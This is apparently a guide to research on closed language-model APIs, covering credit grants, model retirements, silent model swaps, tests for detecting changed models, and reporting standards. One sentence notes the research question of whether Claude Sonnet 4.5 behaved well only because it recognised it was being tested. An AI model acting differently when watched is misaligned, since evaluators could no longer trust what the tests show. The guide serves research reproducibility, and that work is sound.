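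This is fairly good evidence that companies steer research topics, which they do openly, but the evidence that credits change findings is much weaker. Someone could test this by comparing papers funded by a company's credits with similar papers funded in other ways, to see whether the credit-funded papers rated the company's models more highly. Until someone does, a reviewer can reasonably ask who paid for the queries, particularly if the paper ranks the donor's model first.

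The companies give several reasons for being selective. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine to prevent fraud. Anthropic screens proposals for biosecurity risks, and says it can't offer unreleased models or exemptions for safeguard testing if it is to sustain a free, high-volume programme. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that companies can reasonably ask for a research plan and a profile. These reasons justify checking who an applicant is and what she could do with the model. Limited funds explain why a company turns down many good proposals, but not why it prefers one subject to another.

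### What to do before applying

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by doing things in the right order:

1. **Run a pilot with bought credit.** The pilot that measures her costs also shows whether the model accepts the prompts, and it gives her some results for the application.
2. **Check the exact model.** She needs to know that the credits cover it and that people in her field and country can use it.
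3. **Settle doubtful terms in writing.** This includes sensitive prompts, training on outputs and anything the grant would require her to publish. If the provider suspends her account later, its reply will be her best evidence.
4. **Work backwards from the main run.** To start in September with OpenAI credits, she should apply in time for the June review. With a six-month grant, she may prefer to apply later, so that the credits are still valid when reviewers respond.
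5. **Arrange a second source of access.** She should do this before the main run and test her program on it.

A researcher's best second source of model access depends on what she is studying. The political scientist who needs labels for newspaper paragraphs can use another company's model or an open-weight one, provided she checks its labels against the 400 paragraphs she sorted by hand. A researcher who studies Claude itself needs Claude, so she could set aside some departmental money for an account with a cloud company that sells access to it, such as Amazon. She could then keep working if her credits expired or she changed universities. The account wouldn't help if Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere, and she shouldn't use it to get around a suspension.

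## What happens when a model is changed or retired

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days later. The essay *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* estimated that about a hundred papers were affected, based on a count of 96 abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, which was probably an undercount. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using the model "for a limited period of time", but it didn't say how long or how many people it would approve. It recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but anyone who repeated a Codex study on GPT-3.5 and got a different result couldn't have known whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model was responsible.

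Approved researchers had about nine extra months to use the Codex model code-davinci-002 before OpenAI shut it down on 4 January 2024. Providers now usually give more than three days' warning, but even several months' notice can be too short for an academic study.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods if it has safety or legal concerns.

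OpenAI doesn't always keep to these minimums. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for two generally available models. It gave no reason in its list of retirements. It will also shut down every model that customers fine-tuned from these two on the same day, including those from the emergent misalignment experiments. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day, 5 January, will have at most nine days to use the resulting model.

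Anthropic has shortened the minimum notice it promises before retiring a model. Around autumn 2024, *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days. In 2025, Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice and Sonnet 3.5 got 76. Every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

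Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each model, normally a year after its release, though it calls these dates tentative. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026 and is still running, so Anthropic could retire it at any time with two months' notice.

Google's notice periods vary much more. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* says that stable models on Google Cloud typically have a retirement date. In the separate Gemini API, Google gave 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 11 for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro. On 18 September 2026, it said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, records that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and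 replaced them on 1 December.

A model can become unavailable to new users before it shuts down. In the September announcement, Google also limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, so a new team could no longer start a reproduction. OpenAI had done the same with several older models in June 2024.

A researcher may also miss the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model, but someone who finished her queries in May and is still writing the paper in June may not count as active.

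### How long models last

The table below gives the lifetimes of some closed models, using the retirement dates announced by early December 2026. For Google's models, the end of service is the date when another model starts answering requests sent to them.

| Model | Released | End of service | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first snapshot | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 3 years |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
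| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4½ months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5, first snapshot | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 16½ months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | By 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |
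| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks |

GPT-4.5 was only a preview, which was some warning that it might not last. But Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon as generally available models, and replaced 3.7 Flash before its introductory price was due to end. The table somewhat understates recent lifetimes because it leaves out models from 2025 and 2026 that have no retirement date yet. Even so, a researcher who starts a study on a new closed model should probably expect to have it for one to two years, and perhaps much less if it is one of Google's.

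### A study that outlasts its model

Suppose the researcher who studies how often chatbots give in to users had applied to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program in July 2025 and chosen GPT-5, which came out a few weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | She applies for credits |
| September 2025 | OpenAI reviews the application |
| Early November 2025 | The credits arrive |
| Spring 2026 | She runs the main experiment |
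| 11 June 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-5 will shut down in six months |
| Mid-September 2026 | She submits the paper |
| Early November 2026 | The credits expire |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 shuts down |
| Mid-January 2027 | A reviewer asks for another experimental condition |

The expired credits are a minor problem, since one more condition might cost little more than $100 and her department could pay for it. But she can no longer run it on GPT-5 at any ordinary price. If she runs only the new condition on GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's recommended replacement, she won't know whether a difference comes from the new condition or the new model. She would have to repeat all the old conditions too, and her paper would then be about GPT-6.1 Sol instead of GPT-5. Repeating them would cost about $530 in batch, assuming 20,000 calls with 5,000 output tokens each.

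She can still answer a reviewer by running more queries if

*a* + *r* + *p* < *L*

where *a* is the time from the model's release to the arrival of the credits, *r* is the time she takes to do the study and write it up, *p* is the time in peer review, and *L* is the model's lifetime. Here *a* is about 3 months, *r* is 10½ and *p* is 4, for a total of 17½ months against a lifetime of 16. On the same schedule, a model that lasted only 12 months, as Claude Opus 4.1 did, would have shut down before she submitted the paper.

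A researcher who checks for an announced retirement date when she submits could still lose access to the model during review. If the model has passed its earliest retirement date, Anthropic could announce its retirement the next day and withdraw it 60 days later, halfway through a four-month review.

### What happened when a team reran published studies

Dong and colleagues' count of papers that relied on withdrawn models shows how common the problem is, but not how many of those papers could have been reproduced if the models had stayed available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could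 be run. The team reproduced two of the five in part and none in full.

Most papers failed for reasons that had nothing to do with retirement. Of the 85, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to be usable. The team also recorded what went wrong with the 18 promising papers, some of which had several faults:

| Fault | Papers affected, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
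| Missing or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Materials that would not run at all | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| Another online service had closed | 1 |

Three of the 13 papers that would not run used a retired model, and the team found at least one other fault in each. Keeping the old models online would therefore not have been enough to make any of them run. The other two papers with retired models were among the five that ran, but the team had to leave out the parts that needed those models.

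Retirement is harder to fix than most of the other faults because neither the team nor the original authors could bring back a model. The team dealt with other faults by installing older software libraries and correcting some of the code. The original authors might have been able to supply missing files, but the team chose not to ask them, to keep its work independent.

One of the five runnable papers, by Ahmed and colleagues, had tested a way of prompting models to summarise code. The paper relied mostly on Codex, so the team could rerun only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the published scores for that part fell within the team's 95% range from 30 new runs. The proposed method did worse in the reruns on Python and PHP code than the simpler method it had originally beaten.

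In another paper, Pan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. In the replication team's 15 runs, the success rate ranged from about 46% to 55%. Pan and colleagues had not specified which version of GPT-4 they used, so the replication team picked one. The drop could therefore come from a different model version or from some other difference in the set-up. Ten of the 18 sets of research materials also didn't specify the model version.

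The team spent about $590 on API charges to rerun the five studies, some of them only in part. A $1,000 grant would have covered the work, so money was not the main obstacle.

These results cover only OpenAI's models, in one field and one year. They suggest that keeping models available longer would help, but that most of the papers also needed better code and records. Even an official conference badge for reusable materials was a poor guide, because about half the papers with one did not meet its requirements a year later.

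### Open models on someone else's servers

A researcher who queries an open-weight model through an API can still lose access to it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight open models on a commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August the service had withdrawn four of them, all on 15 July. It had also withdrawn six of the seven other models that Sarkar had tried to use or considered as substitutes.

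Unlike with a closed model, someone else can still run the weights. One of the four, Google's Gemma 3 12B, needs about 24 GB of memory at two bytes per weight and fits on a single data-centre GPU. Running it would reproduce the original work closely, though perhaps not exactly. Sarkar requested each model by name and could not verify which weights the service used, so a different result on the downloaded weights might be due to the service.

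The withdrawals also kept Sarkar from finding out why some requests had failed. An earlier version of the study had called models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, inaccessible because so many requests to them failed. Sarkar later realised that the study's program cut off requests after 60 seconds, which may be too short for a model that reasons at length. One of 11 current models took 77.7 seconds to answer a test prompt. Sarkar could no longer test the original models with a longer limit, and had to withdraw the claim.

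### When the name stays but the model changes

Queries to a retired Claude model fail, but Google sends queries for some retired models to a newer one. Since 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 15 December Gemini 4 Carbon will answer requests for Gemini 4 Argon. This keeps businesses' software working, but it is worse for research than an error message. A team that reruns an old script in January could conclude that Argon's behaviour had changed, when every answer had come from Carbon. Releasebot notes that the two models accept requests in the same format, so the script would run without any sign of the switch.

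Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" in May 2026 for the latest model in ChatGPT, and had switched it to a newer version three times by early October, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI announces these changes and recommends other models for serious use. A study that reports only the name "chat-latest", without a date, can't be reproduced even in principle.

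A provider can also fix a fault without changing the model's name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how they processed images and advised customers to rerun any evaluations that used images. A team that tested the models' vision before the fix was measuring a fault that no longer exists. A second team repeating those tests now would get better results and might wrongly suspect the first team of a mistake.

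Dated snapshots are supposed to prevent this kind of confusion, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps its promise not to alter them. Dates are also disappearing from model names. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-6 Sol and Luna give no dated versions, and Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with Claude Opus 4.6. An undated name may still refer to one fixed set of weights, but a researcher can't tell from the name.

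Providers sometimes change or remove ways of using a model while the model itself remains available. Anthropic removed temperature, top_p and top_k from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so repeating an experiment that ran Claude Opus 4.6 at a temperature of zero requires an earlier version of the API. OpenAI shut down its older Assistants API in August 2026. Studies that used it need new code even if their models are still available, and rewriting the code may change the input the model receives.

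### Telling a changed model from ordinary variation

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same query, even at a temperature of zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the provider is processing at the same time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

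Sarkar measured how much answers varied by asking models to list the rules and conditions in a long prompt, then repeating the request up to five times. One way to compare two such lists, *A* and *B*, is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists have four items each and share three, *J* is 3/5, or 0.6. Average *J* ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent, though the top figure came from only three prompts. For 72% of model-prompt combinations, at least two of the repeated lists differed. Labels in the prompts marked most of the items, so the models mainly had to copy them out.

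Varying answers can also make a study look more reproducible than it is. Angermeir and colleagues ran one study of software vulnerabilities 30 times. In one set-up, precision (the share of flagged code that was really vulnerable) ranged from 50% to 82%. The published figure of 75.2% counted as reproduced because it fell inside the team's 95% range, but any figure between 53% and 81% would have counted too. Accuracy in the same set-up stayed between 50% and 54%, so rerunning the study tested that result much more strictly.

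Suppose the researcher finds that a model gives in on 30% of 1,000 questions, each asked once. Six months later, the rate under the same name is 34%. With the variances used earlier (*B* = 0.09 between questions and *W* = 0.12 between repeated answers), the standard error of the difference depends on whether she used the same questions:

| Questions in the second test | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
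|---|---|---|
| A new random set | √(2(*B* + *W*)/1,000) = 2.0 points | 1.95 |
| The same set | √(2*W*/1,000) = 1.5 points | 2.6 |

The four-point rise could easily be chance if she used new questions, but if she reused the same ones, the variation between questions cancels out and the evidence for a real change is fairly strong. Even then, she can't tell what changed, because she sees only the new answers. The provider could have altered the weights, the safety filter or the software that runs the model.

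### Why providers retire old models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives cost as the main reason for retiring models, since cost rises roughly in line with the number of models the company serves. Each model needs processors with its weights loaded, even when few people are using it. Google gave a similar reason for limiting access to Gemini 2.5, saying it needed capacity for both old and new uses.

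In an April 2026 email, OpenAI also said that retirements improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. The email listed 29 models for shutdown, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of six models. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers objected that they had spent a lot of time fine-tuning some of these models, and one talked of moving to open models. Another noticed that the email listed a model OpenAI had already shut down in March, so a researcher should send a test query as well as check the published list.

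Anthropic hasn't published the size or running cost of Claude Opus 3, so this rough estimate of what it might cost to keep the model available to researchers is based on guesses. If one copy needs 32 GPUs at $1.10 per hour each, it costs about $25,700 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. The 8,000-call experiment described earlier brings in $960 at Opus 3's prices, so 27 such experiments a month would cover the GPUs, but not staff costs.

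Demand would be very uneven. Each experiment would take about 80 minutes at a limit of 400,000 tokens per minute, and many groups would want to run theirs shortly before the same conference deadline. Anthropic would then need several copies of the model for a few days and hardly any the following week. A queue would solve much of this problem, since most experiments can wait a day or two. By this estimate, a large AI company could afford to keep an old model for research, but even with a queue, it would probably earn more in most cases by using the processors for a newer model with steady demand.

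### What preserved weights make possible

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting the weights would make any later reproduction impossible. Anthropic also acknowledged that retiring models restricts research on them. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but hasn't set a date.

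In the meantime, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun a study with those weights. The company would have to load them onto suitable processors, run them with compatible software and let outsiders send queries. It would also have to restore any filters or added instructions that affected the original answers, and it has not promised to do any of this.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat product, and on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally, so a reviewer who doubts a paper about Opus 3 can apply to repeat the experiment. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers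 found its character unusually interesting, so a less popular model might not get the same treatment, even if it mattered to a published study.

In some cases, OpenAI customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price. This might suit a business that depends on an old model, but it is unlikely to help a reviewer who wants to send a few hundred queries.

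Authors can lose the ability to repeat their own work. Sarkar cites a 2024 article in which Johnson and Obradovich reported that they could no longer rerun the prompts from one of their published studies, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model text-davinci-003. Readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could generate new answers from the model.

The same problem now affects Apollo Research's question about whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised its tests. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so outside researchers may have a little longer there. After that, they can reanalyse saved answers but will need Anthropic's help to test the model again.

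## Designing and reporting a study that others can check

A researcher can decide how much of her study others will be able to check if the provider retires the model, even though she can't prevent the retirement. Most of what they need is easy to collect while the study is running, but some of it is impossible to recover later.

### Before the first query

It helps to write the claim in two parts. The first is a dated observation, such as "GPT-6 Sol abandoned 30% of its correct answers when users disputed them, in tests between 9 and 20 November 2026", which stays true after OpenAI retires the model. The second is a general claim that someone could test on a different model, such as "chatbots give in more often to users who claim to be experts". The researcher should write down in advance what result would count against the general claim, perhaps a difference of less than five percentage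 points on two other models. This takes an afternoon and makes it harder to present a quirk of one product as a fact about chatbots.

Next she should pin the model by requesting a dated snapshot. If there isn't one, she can record the exact model name in her request, the name returned in the response and the date. Pinning protects her against a provider moving a general name to a newer model halfway through the study. It is free, though an older snapshot may be retired sooner.

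She should also buy access from the provider or an established cloud company. *Real Money, Fake Models* examined "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different outputs from the official ones. A researcher who turns to a cheap reseller when her credits run out could end up publishing results about an unknown model.

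### While the study runs

Repeated calls show how much the answers vary by chance, and they are more useful if the researcher shuffles all 20,000 calls and spreads them over several days. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If she had run all her "expert" conversations during the faults and the others a month later, the faults could have looked like an effect of expertise. Shuffling prevents this and takes only a few lines of code.

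The most valuable habit is to save every request and its unprocessed response. Each record should include the time, the model name, all the settings, any added instructions, the token counts and any error message. Records of 20,000 calls take up roughly 200 MB, so storage costs almost nothing unless the conversations contain personal data and need a secure archive.

Saving raw responses mainly lets her correct her own mistakes. Suppose her program counts the model as giving in whenever an answer contains "you're right". If a reader later points out that it misses "good point, I was wrong", she can rescore all the answers in a few minutes. If she kept only the yes-or-no labels, she would have to pay for the whole run again, and could do so only if the model were still available. She should switch on saving, and any reasoning summaries she wants, before the pilot. Sarkar added the option to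 save raw outputs partway through the 2026 study of repeated answers, so two of its 22 prompts have no raw outputs.

She should then run the same protocol on an open-weight model. This tests the general claim and gives other teams at least one part of the study they can rerun for as long as someone keeps the weights. On the hardware assumed earlier, generating 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens from a 70-billion-weight model would take four rented H100s just under three hours and cost about $33. The closed model's API credits can't pay for this, so she needs a little money from elsewhere. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) advises recording where and when she downloaded the weights and keeping a copy if she can, since developers sometimes update or remove their files.

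Finally, she should archive the code, prompts, raw responses, scoring rules and model identifiers in a repository with a permanent address. Angermeir and colleagues put each study they reran into a container, which packages the study's code with the right versions of the software it needs. She can do the same, then ask a colleague to run it on a clean computer. This takes a day or two of staff time and catches the missing files and version conflicts that stopped so many of the published studies from running.

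### A paper that saved its API traffic

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) is a good recent example to follow. Oksanen asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write the 253 weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. After each attempt, a program simulated the result and sent the scores back to the model. Each session allowed up to 25 attempts.

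Oksanen saved all requests and responses word for word. A table in the paper lists each model's identifier, interface, reasoning effort, output limits and lack of tools, and the text gives the date of the four sessions, 7 November 2026. An appendix reproduces the prompt. The paper also reports that in one session the program rejected a valid attempt because of a parsing error, and that in another the model used up its output limit before proposing anything.

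The paper prints every weight of the four networks that the models wrote. Anyone can put those numbers into a simulator and see whether the tractor stays on its path, without sending a single query. The claim that a language model wrote a working controller will therefore outlive both models. (All four networks also steered a real tractor around a test field.)

Its comparison of the two models is much less durable. When repairing an existing network, GPT-6 Astra edited the old weights, while Fable 5.1 deleted most of them and started again. But each model had only one session, and when Oksanen gave the newer Fable 5.2 the same task, it edited the weights as Astra had. Oksanen says the API cost allowed only one session per case. The four sessions produced 667,000 output tokens, which would cost about $27 at Fable 5.2's current price, excluding input. A $1,000 credit grant could probably have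 paid for several repeats of each session, which would have shown whether the difference was real.

### Three kinds of checking

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Angermeir and colleagues quote the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions: a *reproduction* uses the original authors' materials, and a *replication* uses materials that another team developed independently. They found that rerunning a study of a commercial model often fits neither definition, because the model may have changed even if the code has not. For a study that ran on credits, it is more helpful to ask what the checker still needs than which term applies.

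| Kind of check | What it needs | What it can find | After the closed model retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing the saved outputs | Raw responses and code | Errors in scoring, statistics or interpretation | Still possible |
| Rerunning on the same model | The code, the settings and the model | Lucky results, undisclosed choices, settings the paper left out | Impossible without the provider's help |
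| Repeating on another model | The protocol | Claims that are too general | Still possible |

Researchers can use saved outputs to check how reliable a result is even after they lose access to the models. After losing access to half the models in the study of repeated answers, Sarkar used the 293 saved outputs and measurements to test the models' ranking by consistency, drawing thousands of random samples of the prompts to see how often the ranking stayed the same. The least consistent model came last in 99% of the samples, but the top two kept their places in only 68%, so the data were not enough to identify the most consistent model.

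Sarkar also found that the ranking depended on an unrecorded choice about how to combine results from prompts the study had tested twice. A different but equally reasonable rule changed the figures for four of the eight models. The saved outputs also made it possible to check something new, whether consistent answers were correct. Models found 86% of the labelled items on average, but the most consistent models were not always the most accurate. If Sarkar had kept only summary tables, readers would have been unable to check about half of the paper.

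Reanalysis can't show whether the saved answers were typical. If a fault at the provider affected them all, every later analysis will repeat the error. Only a rerun on the same model can reveal this, so another team should ideally attempt one soon after publication, while the model is more likely to be available. A colleague could also rerun a few hundred calls before submission.

Repeating the study on another model tests the general claim. If three newer models also give in more often to supposed experts, the claim becomes more credible. If they don't, the original observation may still be correct for the date it was made, because the developers may have since trained the behaviour away.

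### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A researcher can look for changes in a model whose name has stayed the same by comparing a sample of its output from the start of the study with a later sample. Three published tests do this in different ways.

#### Log-probabilities

The most sensitive test uses log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, so the test averages them over several requests. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the first sample, *b*ᵢ is its average in the second and *n* is the number of different tokens, the test computes

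*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

It then shuffles the requests between the two samples many times and recalculates *S*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues measured the test's error rate using 290 altered versions of five open models, some of which differed only very slightly from the originals. The test's AUC was 0.915, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Sampling once an hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices.

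Anyone who tests that often needs a stricter threshold, since a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year. When the team monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months, it flagged only very large jumps. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most remain unconfirmed because the providers it contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details.

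None of the 37 changes occurred on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. This is some of the first evidence on whether OpenAI keeps its promise not to alter snapshots, and it is encouraging but limited. The 19 endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

#### Prompts with two equally likely answers

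The 2026 test by Chauvin and colleagues can detect changes to a model's weights without log-probabilities. It starts by finding prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at a temperature of zero the model sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then begins with the same token every time.

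Taking too few samples can make an unchanged model look as if it has changed. If the model picks each of two tokens half the time, three new samples will all be the same in 25% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ten samples. Chauvin and colleagues keep the cost down by averaging over five prompts with three samples each. Their method scores 0.9 and costs about $2.20 for a year of hourly tests. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes also appears in the hosting company Together AI's own log, which shows that requests for one Mistral model had started going to a different one.

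#### Whole answers

Neither test suits the strongest closed models, whose APIs no longer offer the outputs and settings it needs. The third test needs only ordinary answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token. They then compute

*D* = (average matches within the first sample) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

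If both samples come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. With 25 prompts, ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected 77.4% of cases in which Gao and colleagues had watermarked a model's output or stored its weights less precisely to save memory. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models failed the test against the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1.

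This test is weaker against subtle changes, scoring only 0.67 on the slightly altered models in the 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues. Because it covers only the prompts in the test, passing it doesn't prove that a provider is serving the right model, as *Real Money, Fake Models* also warns.

The researcher already has the first sample, because her main run contains ten answers to every conversation. At the end of the study she can repeat 25 of the conversations ten times each, which costs about $7 in batch on GPT-6 Sol. If one model in ten changes during a study of this length, and the test works as well as it did for Gao and colleagues, a detected change would be real about 63% of the time. If the test detects no change, the chance that the model changed falls from 10% to under 3%. The test is worth $7, but if it detects a change, she should investigate further before accusing the provider.

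### What to report

Several groups have written reporting guidelines. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, June 2026) presents the consensus of 81 authors. Michaelov and colleagues add a checklist for judging whether a model is open enough to support the claim being made. Sarkar notes that Baltes and colleagues, in their guidelines for software engineering, ask for records of the sessions themselves. A researcher should use the guidelines for her field and add a few sentences about the credits.

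Here is how the statement might read for the study of disputed answers. The details are invented, but the costs follow from the prices given earlier.

> The study queried GPT-6 Sol through OpenAI's batch API between 9 and 20 November 2026, under the identifier "gpt-6-sol", because OpenAI listed no dated snapshot. Reasoning effort was medium, with no tools or system instructions. The program sent 20,000 requests in random order (500 conversations, four conditions, ten repeats) and resent 2,000 whose answers it could not read. The author repeated 25 conversations on 4 December and found no significant change in the model's answers. The author also ran the same protocol on Llama 3.1 70B. The archive holds every request and raw response, including the unreadable ones, along with the code and scoring rules. OpenAI donated $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program, and the study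 used $590 of them. The author's department paid $11 for a pilot and $33 for rented processors. OpenAI reviewed the proposal before awarding the credits. It had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and did not see the paper before submission. The author has no other financial relationship with OpenAI.

The grant amount helps readers judge whether the budget limited the design. Readers should also know that the company chose which proposal to support. If OpenAI had also raised her rate limits, switched off a filter or helped with the code, she would need to say so, since another team might not get the same help. Naming only "OpenAI" in the acknowledgements would leave out nearly all of this.

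### The dispute over closed models in science

Some researchers think closed models are a poor basis for science even when authors document them well. Anna Rogers argued in April 2023 that researchers can't meaningfully study them. Willison quotes her in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* as saying that anything "not open and reasonably reproducible" can't be a required baseline, meaning a system that authors must compare their own method with.

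*Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024) puts the burden of justification on the author. Spirling had earlier objected that companies don't reveal what they trained their models on and may change them at any time, according to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to psychology and recommends prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their methods. McLoughlin and Spirling also helped write the behavioural-science reporting checklist.

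Some publications have adopted similar rules. Michaelov and colleagues report that ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major NLP conferences, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Psychological Science's *Special Issue Call for Submissions*, with a deadline of March 2027, goes further: it requires authors to make their entire process reproducible and excludes "black box commercial offerings" where a language model is part of the technical workflow.

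Michaelov and colleagues give the most detailed version of the case, because they separate the kinds of claim a study might make:

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
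| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain the internal mechanism | No | Sometimes |

They say "only in principle" partly because they know of no provider that offers exact model versions, lasting access to them and credible assurance of both. They also note that an API may add hidden instructions or filters, so a result may describe the whole product rather than the model alone.

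There are still good reasons to study closed models. A study of whether GPT-6 Sol gives in to its users has to use GPT-6 Sol, and it should test the whole product because that is what those users get. If outsiders stopped studying closed models, only the companies that sell them would test them. Sometimes a researcher also needs an ability that no open model has yet. And a dated observation keeps some value after the model has gone, as an old opinion poll does. Nobody can repeat a poll from 2023, but a historian can compare it with one from 2026 if the pollster recorded the questions and the sample.

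The critics' case is much stronger when the model is only a tool. The political scientist is using GPT-6 Luna just to get reliable labels for newspaper paragraphs. If an open-weight model matches her own labels about as well as Luna does, she should use it, because others can then rerun her whole study. The same applies to the many papers that use a closed model to grade another model's answers. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) singles out that practice as especially vulnerable to model retirements. The guide accepts a limited role for research through APIs, but warns that someone who studies agreeableness only in GPT-5.2 will miss how much models differ.

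Requiring researchers to justify using a closed model therefore seems a better general rule than excluding closed models. The justification adds a paragraph to the paper, and it lets readers see when the reasons are weak. Free credits may explain why a researcher chose a closed model, but they don't show that the research question required one.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Did the study need a closed model?** If the model was only a tool, ask how an open-weight one performs on a sample of the data.
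2. **Does the abstract claim more than the study tested?** "Language models give in to experts" needs evidence from several models, while a claim about GPT-6 Sol in November 2026 does not.
3. **Can you recalculate one main result from the raw responses?** Trying this takes an hour or two and tells you more than a statement that the data are available.
4. **What happened to failed or unreadable answers?** If the model fails more often in one condition, leaving those answers out can create a difference that isn't real.
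5. **Could the model have changed during the study?** Look for dates, a shuffled order and a comparison between early and late answers.
6. **When will the provider retire the model?** If it has only two months left, ask for any extra condition in the first round of review, because the authors may be unable to run it in the second.
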